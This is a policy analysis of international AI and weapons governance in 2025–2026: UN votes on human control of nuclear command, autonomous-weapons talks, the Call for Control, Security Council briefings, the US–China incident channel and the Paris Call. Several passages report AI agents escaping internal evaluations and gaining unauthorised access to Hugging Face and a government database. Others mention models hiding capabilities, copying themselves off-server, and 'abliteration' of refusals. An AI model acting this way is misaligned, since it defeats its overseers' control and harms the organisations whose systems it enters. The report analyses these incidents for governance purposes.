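The resolution is not binding, despite the word "demands". It takes note of the Biden–Xi affirmation and the British and French policy, so its sponsors were partly asking governments to repeat what they had already said. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

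| State | Vote | Its own position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | A human "in the loop" in all cases (2026) |
| United Kingdom | Against | Human political control "at all times" (2022) |
| France | Against | Joint commitment with the US and UK (2022) |
| Russia | Against | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" (2026) |
| China | Abstained | Biden–Xi understanding (2024); human responsibility for weapons (2025) |
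| India | Abstained | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

Israel and North Korea also voted against, and the Arms Control Association lists no comparable statement from either.

### Why they opposed a principle they accept

The three Western powers gave a single reason for voting against the resolution. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, they said it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and they repeated their commitment to human control. The complaint has some substance, because the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, and an AI system could also prevent a war by recognising a false alarm faster than a human would. But this imbalance does not by itself explain a vote against. Switzerland made much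 the same criticism and voted in favour, and Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities and abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript.

Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia called it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves, and that China's reasoning was similar. That argument is weakened by the Arms Control Association's finding in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had no active talks on how to put the principle into practice. Pakistan objected that the resolution dealt only with command systems and missed other nuclear risks from AI. It also thought the text ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

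The resolution is broader than the Biden–Xi understanding because it covers whole command systems, including those that supply warnings. That breadth may have mattered to China, which had endorsed only the narrower wording. It does less to explain the votes of Britain, France and the United States, whose 2022 promise already covered the actions that inform a decision.

More likely, those three object to other states supervising them. A government can interpret and revise a promise it makes in its own words, but a yearly item at the General Assembly gives more than 180 states without nuclear weapons a chance to ask how it is keeping that promise. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create.

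Customary international law binds states without a treaty and develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers sometimes cite General Assembly votes as evidence of that belief, so a government that dislikes where a text may lead has a reason to put its opposition on record. The three governments did this for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In the same statement, they rejected any argument that it contributes to customary law, though they didn't make that argument about the AI resolution.

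On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations press release lists the five opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States therefore opposed both resolutions, while Britain and France were willing to let the UN discuss AI in warfare and objected only when the weapons were nuclear.

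The sponsors had already weakened the resolution to win support. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition while the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back". In New Delhi, removing disputed language had won the support of the United States and Britain. The same approach failed here, probably because Mexico kept what the nuclear powers disliked most, the idea that the Assembly should have any say.

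The votes against are thus poor evidence that any of these governments wants to let AI launch a nuclear weapon. They are much better evidence of how governments view international limits, since seven nuclear-armed states accept this limit as national policy but none of them voted for a mild international version of it.

### Votes on autonomous weapons

The Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has done so every year since. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all member states, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes in December. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

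| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Six states, including Israel, Russia and the United States |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – |

The full Assembly figures for 2024 and 2025 are from Human Rights Watch (2024) and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the latest figure is from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Small changes in the totals mean little, since they partly reflect which states were present. In 2024, for example, five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted for the resolution in the full Assembly, raising its support to 166.

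More significantly, some countries have changed their position on the resolutions. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2025. India, by contrast, voted against the first resolution but not the second. Russia has opposed the resolutions throughout, so the two largest nuclear powers have both been opposed since 2025.

The United States might have reversed its position because the 2025 text was more demanding. The 2024 resolution opened talks in New York to all member states. The 2025 resolution asked the parties to an existing weapons convention to complete the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Neither resolution prohibits any weapon.

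The vote on military AI suggests that US policy had changed. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States supported a similar resolution in 2024. It voted against the 2025 version, even though that resolution mainly arranged three days of informal discussion. The United States' *Explanation of vote* says the Trump administration will reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and that deciding AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The United States stayed away from the discussions, held in Geneva in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

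The American delegation said it welcomed engagement on the subject outside the UN. If it had objected only to using the General Assembly, it could have supported binding rules in a smaller forum where it had a veto, such as the one that met in Geneva in November 2026.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties can add rules on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal. Human Rights Watch accuses a handful of military powers of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that the Assembly's resolution sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW. The objection was predictable, because Russia can block decisions in the CCW but not in the Assembly, where it can be outvoted.

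The convention has produced prohibitions, including a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which was agreed before any army had used them widely. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas armies are already using increasingly autonomous drones. Alarm about these drones has grown with the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. The next month, the parties agreed to spend up to 20 days over the following two years formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts agreed a text in September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken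 the text.

The parties then met for a week to decide what to do with the text. Around 100 states wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. The Science Diplomat reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

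After an all-night session of the conference, the parties agreed early on Saturday 21 November to develop rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, quotes the mandate as "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, and attributes the failure to agree on a treaty to Russian objections.

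Observers disagreed about whether this was progress. The Guardian called it a collapse. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, emphasised that diplomats had not agreed to negotiate a binding ban. A participating diplomat told Reuters that the military powers had raised many obstacles to a binding protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

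The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one because the experts are now to write an instrument, not just formulate elements of one. The timetable is much closer to what the treaty's supporters wanted than to the American proposal. But the parties have made no progress on legal force in three years, and every government can still veto the result. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council three days later that states should urgently launch treaty negotiations. He evidently did not think they had begun.

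The United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons even in the CCW in Geneva, where it had a veto, so its objection cannot be only to the General Assembly as a forum. But it was willing to discuss voluntary rules on a slow timetable, which is more than it offered on nuclear command.

### The precedent of 1961

The Assembly has voted before to restrict the great powers' weapons. On 24 November 1961 it declared that any state using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter and commit "a crime against mankind and civilization". The vote was 55 to 20, with 26 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and most of their allies voted against, and the Soviet Union voted in favour.

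The resolution did not change its opponents' military plans. The United States and its allies still relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if they were losing a conventional war in Europe. The Soviet Union gave up nothing by voting in favour, since it kept building its arsenal while the vote embarrassed its rivals. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation explains that at least as well as a declaration that most nuclear powers rejected.

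The majority vote for the 1961 resolution did not make law either. The Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to consult governments about a conference to sign a convention against nuclear use, but no such convention followed. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered the 1961 resolution and later ones. It found them a clear sign of deep concern, but held that they fell short of proving a customary ban because so many states had voted against them or abstained. A government worried about customary law therefore had reason to vote against such resolutions.

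The 2025 resolution on nuclear command had the support of 69 per cent of the states that voted, compared with 54 per cent for the 1961 resolution. But one of the leading nuclear powers voted for the 1961 resolution, and none voted for the 2025 one. More importantly, the opponents in 1961 rejected the rule itself because their defence depended on being free to break it, while most of the opponents in 2025 said they already followed the rule they were voting on. The rule on nuclear command is therefore more likely to hold, but mainly because the states it restricts want to keep it, and the resolution did little to bring that about.

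### What a majority can begin

A majority at the General Assembly can put a subject on the agenda every year, commission reports and make governments explain themselves in public. Over time this may produce the missing definitions. Switzerland complained that the nuclear command resolution did not address the particular difficulties of ensuring human control, or set out concretely enough how the work should continue. Another resolution could correct both faults without any nuclear power's consent.

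A majority can also start negotiating a treaty. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to open talks on banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted the text the following July. Governments that wanted to ban landmines went outside the CCW when its parties could agree only on restrictions in 1996, and they did the same for cluster munitions a decade later. The 100 or so states that wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons could now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW too. Such a treaty would bind the states that joined and could stop their companies from making or exporting the weapons.

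A treaty on autonomous weapons could not bind Russia, Israel or the United States without their consent. Members might also leave if a hostile neighbour kept the weapons. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Autonomous weapons would be harder to give up than landmines if they turned out to decide battles. Cheating would also be harder to detect. A drone that needs a pilot's approval before it fires and one that does not may differ only in their software, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking.

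An outside treaty on nuclear command would achieve almost nothing, because the states willing to sign it have no nuclear weapons. Checking compliance would mean examining some of the most secret systems any government owns. Even with full access, an inspector would struggle to judge whether an officer had considered a machine's warning or simply passed it on. Progress on nuclear command depends on the nuclear powers holding the talks that Russia said should come first.

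## September 2026: leaders, the Security Council and the US–China incident channel

In the months before the UN General Assembly met in September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests and got into other organisations' computer systems. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then publicly supported slowing AI development. Within one week, more than 20 national leaders, the Security Council and the presidents of the United States and China addressed the risks of AI.

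### The Call for Control, clause by clause

Finland and Norway launched the one-page Call for Control on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its signatories say that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They mention recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. These leaders could cite actual incidents, though on a much smaller scale than the potential harm governments had written about at Bletchley.

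In the first of three clauses, the leaders call for companies to have transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". No summit declaration had included a call for mandatory testing. But a company can drop its own rules whenever it likes, so only a law can make testing mandatory, and the leaders do not ask governments to pass one in this clause. The clause also leaves open what should happen when a model fails, so a developer could run every test, publish alarming results, release the model the next day and still comply.

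Testing before deployment may also come too late, because a model can do harm during the test. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July escaped during an internal evaluation, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). To prevent a repeat, governments would need rules on how companies run tests and use unreleased models. The organisers of the red-lines campaign asked for rules on internal models three days later.

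The leaders also want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". How much is sufficient depends on the risk. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers may need only an ordinary account. One who suspects that a model is hiding what it can do may need a version without safeguards, the model's internal reasoning and records of its training. The clause leaves open who decides what is sufficient, and companies have reason to prefer a narrow reading. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already asked for more in an essay of 12 September, which called for independent evaluators to have complete access to frontier laboratories, as Roytburg reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

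In the second clause, the leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Incident reporting is probably the most practical idea in the text. The Center on International Cooperation reports that on 23 September Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister and a signatory, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. The developer was in one country and the victim in another, so a purely national reporting system could easily leave the victim's government uninformed. California, for example, requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state's own officials. Sharing reports would not restrict any model, but governments would struggle to enforce a limit without knowing when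 companies had crossed it.

The third clause is the most ambitious and the most tentative. Under it, UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". This revives the idea of shared thresholds, which governments had dropped after Seoul.

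Before such an institution could work, states would have to agree which capabilities matter and how to measure them. They might choose, for example, a model's ability to do, without human help, most of the research needed to build a better one. The institution would then have to learn from the company or its government that the company had reached that threshold, and both might prefer to keep quiet. If it found out, it would call a meeting, but the clause gives the meeting no power to halt development. The threshold would therefore constrain the developer less than the companies' own promise in Seoul to stop in extreme cases. Agreeing on the trigger in advance might still be useful, because governments would not have to argue during a crisis about whether there was one.

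None of the three clauses is itself a limit, and the signatories promise very little themselves. They tell companies what to do in the first clause and refer the hardest question to the UN's whole membership in the third. The second is the only one they could begin to carry out among themselves.

### Who signed and who did not

The list of 21 September has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Eight of the countries are in the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

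Other counts differ slightly. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 countries plus the Commission for the version that the Dutch government released a day later. Either another country had joined by then, or the count of 21 already included the Commission. The figure of 22 matches both the number of names on the first list and the Dutch total including the Commission. The statement remained open to leaders of other countries.

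Twenty countries signed at the launch, about a tenth of the UN's membership and far fewer than the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A smaller number is roughly what one would expect when countries are asked for more. Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds, 18 did not sign at the launch.

The first two clauses required little new from the European signatories, because the EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The text was mainly a change of emphasis for von der Leyen, who had argued in Paris that Europe must accelerate. But signing carried some diplomatic risk, because the signatories were asking for an international body that Washington was sure to dislike. Some of them also have more influence over frontier AI than one would expect from the models built in their countries. The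 Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

None of the governments that had hosted an AI summit (Britain, South Korea, France and India) was on the list, and neither was Japan. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called the French absence especially conspicuous, given that Germany, Spain and the Netherlands had signed, but said it should not be read as opposition. France was still absent on 23 September, and its minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. Hostility to rules is a poor explanation, because France's foreign minister called for global rules in the Security Council that same day. France may have preferred to lead an initiative of its own, as it did in November.

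Britain said it had refused the Paris text because it did too little on security. The Call for Control was much stronger on security, but Britain did not sign that at its launch either, which makes this most favourable explanation of its refusal in Paris harder to accept. According to Stanciuc, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. That gave Britain some reason to avoid a text that Washington opposed, but it had given no sign of what its own agreement would contain.

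Neither the United States nor China signed the Call. The American position was predictable, and China's fits its record of endorsing only summit texts without thresholds. Another possible explanation is that China had no part in drafting the Call, which was launched by mostly Western leaders.

### The General Assembly debate

About two thirds of the speakers at the General Assembly's debate raised AI, which hardly any had mentioned four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation adds that, just before the session opened, António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

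The speakers wanted different things. Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing risks, backed by independent oversight. President Lula of Brazil complained of "a race with no ethical boundaries" and accused a few technology companies of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. President Lee of South Korea was more worried that AI's benefits would be unevenly spread, and promised a global AI hub to apply the technology to health, food and climate change.

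Emmanuel Macron said countries had to be able to audit AI models instead of relying on a few private companies, according to the Global Times. He also said that a race to develop frontier models was already under way and that France intended to take part. A government trying to catch up has more reason to want rules that bind the leading companies than a general slowdown that would also hold back its own.

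Donald Trump spoke on 22 September, the day after the Call for Control appeared. His rejection of any "globalist scheme" to control AI was about international bodies, but he also said of AI more generally, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Roytburg reports that Trump compared people who fear AI with those who had warned about global warming, and refused to "stifle growth" in something he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution. He had earlier called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and written that the only safeguard it needed was a president with a high IQ.

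Trump also promised that the United States would watch AI closely and keep its lead safely and responsibly. Even so, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) argued that the White House and its allies were alone in insisting that American AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments, and that Trump's stance contrasted even with Xi Jinping's.

### What the experts asked of the Security Council

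The Security Council met the next day. It had debated AI a year earlier, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, called the meeting and argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyber-attacks and in biological and chemical weapons. That would make AI a matter of international security and so part of the Council's job.

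Four people from outside government briefed the members: Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Amodei; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked. France had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, but neither briefed the members. The table draws mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

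| Speaker | Incidents | Standards and checks | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and shared reporting | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Licences for frontier AI |
| Altman | Fast reporting and classification; secure channels for warnings | Common ways to measure capabilities and risks | No building of systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe |
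| Amodei | Notification of incidents that matter to global security | Common tests; ways for states to verify commitments | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full records of what an agent did | Stronger global standards for monitoring | – |

All four wanted better incident reporting, but they disagreed more about restrictions. Bengio's licences would be the most demanding, since developers would need a government's permission before going ahead. He rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. Delangue was the least alarmed about AI itself. He thought the greater danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful systems, and he wanted more open-source tools. He also warned against science-fiction imagery that frightens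 the public.

Altman's principle closely resembles what OpenAI had already accepted in Seoul, though he stated it as a rule for every company. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

The executives may have risked very little by asking for international rules the day after their own president had rejected the idea. They may also favour regulation because it burdens their rivals, as JD Vance suspects of incumbents. But Amodei, at least, was already facing consequences for his position. Trump had singled him out by name in a post about the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. And an executive who has told the Security Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" will find it harder to oppose a law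 by claiming that the risks are imaginary.

Amodei's ban is the proposed restriction most likely to win the permanent members' support. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons, and Trump said in 2025 that he wanted to use AI to enforce it. The Council could also build on Resolution 1540, which covers weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors, by requiring states to make AI developers prevent their models from helping with such weapons. But the ban would do little about loss of control over AI, which was the main reason for the meeting.

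### How the permanent members answered

Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, summarise what the five governments said.

France was the most ambitious. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that companies must not develop new capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control the risks, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN. Taken literally, the first idea would limit AI development, because companies would have to wait whenever safety research fell behind, but Barrot did not say who would enforce this.

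The British foreign secretary said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and its developers are transparent, and that countries would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation. This was a stronger endorsement of regulation than British ministers had given in New Delhi. The British government had promised an AI bill but had not published it by the end of 2025.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. These general principles would not require a Chinese company to change anything. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which is weaker than proposing it.

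Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia took a similar position. Its deputy ambassador said that human control over AI should come first, but that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus.

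The Council held a briefing and did not vote. If France or Britain proposed binding rules, the United States and Russia would probably veto them, since both had just said they wanted to leave such decisions to national governments.

### The US–China incident channel

Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit while the Council was meeting. Late on 25 September the White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. At the UN three days earlier, Trump had dismissed fears about AI. Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

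*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements side by side. They are almost identical, with two differences. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The American version also says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese one says "in November 2026". The word "next" suggests that both sides counted earlier talks as the first exchange. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before.

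Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security at the talks before the summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Incidents might include an attack by criminals using a Chinese model, an American agent escaping from a test, or a near miss that never leaves a company's servers. Each government would probably want the other to report all of these while reporting as few as possible itself.

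Such an arrangement can be much more precise about when each side should call, as a Cold War agreement shows. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They also promised advance notice of certain missile launches.

The new channel could be valuable without restricting anybody. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers, and their government might suspect an attack. A quick message from Washington could explain that it was an accident. But a government that had ordered an attack would send the same message, so Beijing would have little reason to believe it without evidence. The full records of an agent's actions that Delangue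 wanted companies to share would help, although they might reveal a company's secrets, and the White House could pass on only what the company had told it.

A channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. The two governments seem to be aware of this problem. At the summit they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on regular official contact and crisis management as an attempt to make the stability between the two countries last longer.

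It is less certain what happened to the dialogue. On 11 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries had launched it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. This suggests that the exchange went ahead roughly on schedule, but a single remark from one side is thin evidence, and it does not show that officials discussed limits. Both governments had described the purpose as exchanging views. The Chinese government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

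The arrangement does not limit AI, since neither country gave up any freedom to develop or use it. Unlike the Call for Control, though, it includes both of the states that matter most. The two governments also accepted, at the highest level, that AI incidents could be serious enough to need an emergency line, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

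On 29 September, a week after telling the UN that he would not rein in AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use the new name but did not change the legal definition of AI.

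The Accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards they should audit against are settled.

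All six companies had accepted the Seoul commitments, if SpaceX is counted through xAI. The Accord adds an outside check, the most obvious thing those commitments lacked. Microsoft and Amazon also signed in Seoul but are not among the six.

The effect of the audits will depend on details that are not yet settled. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets what those auditors must examine and punishes false reports. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could leave without breaking any law. No known part of the arrangement requires a company to delay or withdraw a model after a bad audit. The demand for a safety team is modest, since several of the six companies already had one.

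### Whether Washington objects to limits or to foreign control

The Accord weakens the claim that the Trump administration opposes all oversight of frontier AI. Its use of outside auditors is close to the "independent evaluation" in the Call for Control, which the United States had declined to join eight days earlier. The administration apparently found a version of the idea acceptable once it was American, voluntary and under the president's name. Similarly, it promises to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but voted against a UN resolution asking for the same thing.

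The administration has also acted against an AI company at home. According to Roytburg, it had stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Holding up a release restricts a frontier developer far more than anything in the summit declarations. But the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. The episode shows that the government can stop a model, but not that it would do so because the model was dangerous, or that it would treat a friendlier company the same way.

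Other evidence suggests that the US government objects to limits themselves. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led chip alliance. He said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He was speaking to partners, with no UN body or hostile power involved, so fear of foreign control cannot be the whole explanation. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. At the Security Council, Kratsios argued against a pause as well as global governance.

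The most plausible reading is that the administration rejects international control on principle but merely prefers to avoid domestic limits. It has repeated its opposition to international control in every forum since September 2025. Its position on domestic limits seems more likely to change in response to events, since the Accord came shortly after the summer's incidents and pressure from the companies themselves. But the Accord contains no limit, so it cannot show that Washington would accept one.

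If Washington objected only to foreign control, countries could each adopt similar limits without a treaty or an international agency, and compare their auditors' results. China would still want some proof that American companies were complying, and a president's voluntary arrangement with those companies provides very little. The first real test will come if an auditor reports that one of the six companies is continuing with a model it cannot control, and the White House has to decide whether to stop the company.

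## The Paris Call of November 2026 and the Secretary-General's one-year deadline

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 national leaders, AI executives and researchers, in person and by video. France had not joined the Call for Control seven weeks earlier, but it now had its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and companies signed it together, and each group made promises in it. Two weeks later António Guterres asked every government to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year.

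### What the signatories promised

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories make commitments on how to evaluate frontier models, who is accountable for their safety, and how to share news of serious incidents. The wording of these commitments varies greatly in strength.

| Subject | What the signatories undertake | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | All are "committed to establishing" a common one | Firm, but with no date |
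| Test results | All "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Firm, but no rule on what counts as sensitive |
| Safety standards | All commit to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Firm where such standards exist |
| Outside evaluation | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Heavily softened |
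| Shutdown | Developers will put in place ways to shut down models "within their control" | Firm |
| Open models | Developers "acknowledge" the risk that people remove safeguards | No commitment to act |
| Liability | Governments "recognize the need" for clear law on large-scale damage | No commitment to act |
| Incident reporting | All "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements | Mostly softened |
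| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Firm |

The evaluation framework is to focus on cyber-attacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". A standard format for results would be useful because laboratories can now test for the same ability with different tasks, tools and time limits, which makes their results impossible to compare. Governments would need comparable results before they could agree on a shared threshold. But that threshold would depend on findings about weapons or unreleased models, which are the findings that companies and governments are most likely to call sensitive.

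The Call is inconsistent on outside evaluation. All the signatories make an unqualified promise of compliance with safety standards, backed by "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The developers' own clause, a few lines later, has two qualifications. Developers will support outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits no outside evaluators could therefore reply that this is its existing practice. The leaders behind the Call for Control, which companies did not sign, had asked for mandatory testing before deployment. There is no public evidence of who asked for the qualifications in the Paris Call, so it is unclear whether companies bargained for them.

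What "strict compliance" means depends on which national authority has jurisdiction. In the EU, the AI Act gives regulators standards to enforce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the US federal government mostly deals with them through voluntary agreements. If it recognises the minimum standards due in January under the White House Accord, the companies' Paris promise will cover standards that are optional in the US.

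The shutdown clause is the most concrete commitment the developers accept. It covers training and internal use as well as released products, so it would have applied to the OpenAI agents that escaped from an internal test in July. But the words "within their control" exclude copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. They would also exclude a model that had copied itself to a rented server, which is one of the main dangers a shutdown mechanism should guard against. The developers promise only to have the mechanism, and do not say what would oblige them to use it.

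The developers address open models separately. They acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for disabling the part of a model's internal processing that makes it refuse dangerous requests. They add that anyone addressing this risk should preserve the benefits of open models. Several signatories, including Mistral and Hugging Face, depend on open models for their business.

Governments and companies commit to early warning in general terms but are much more cautious about the details. They see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones, including failures of control and warning signs of serious harm. They will then explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what its scope could be. In September, the leaders had asked governments more directly to share reports of serious incidents.

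The commitment on whistleblowers is better. Governments agree to provide channels through which employees can report systemic risks on reasonable grounds, without fear of legal or professional retaliation. A confidential channel is fairly easy to provide, but preventing retaliation requires employment law, and many of the people with the most to report work in California. A Norwegian official could take a report from an engineer in San Francisco but could not stop the engineer's employer from firing them.

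### What the Call leaves out

The Paris Call contains no prohibitions, common limits on risk, dates or penalties. The word "threshold" does not appear in it, although the signatories cite the Call for Control, which mentioned thresholds, as part of their groundwork. They also cite the company commitments from Seoul but do not repeat the promise to stop developing a model in extreme cases. A developer could therefore find that its model was dangerous, publish the non-sensitive results in the agreed format and continue developing it, unless a national standard prevented this.

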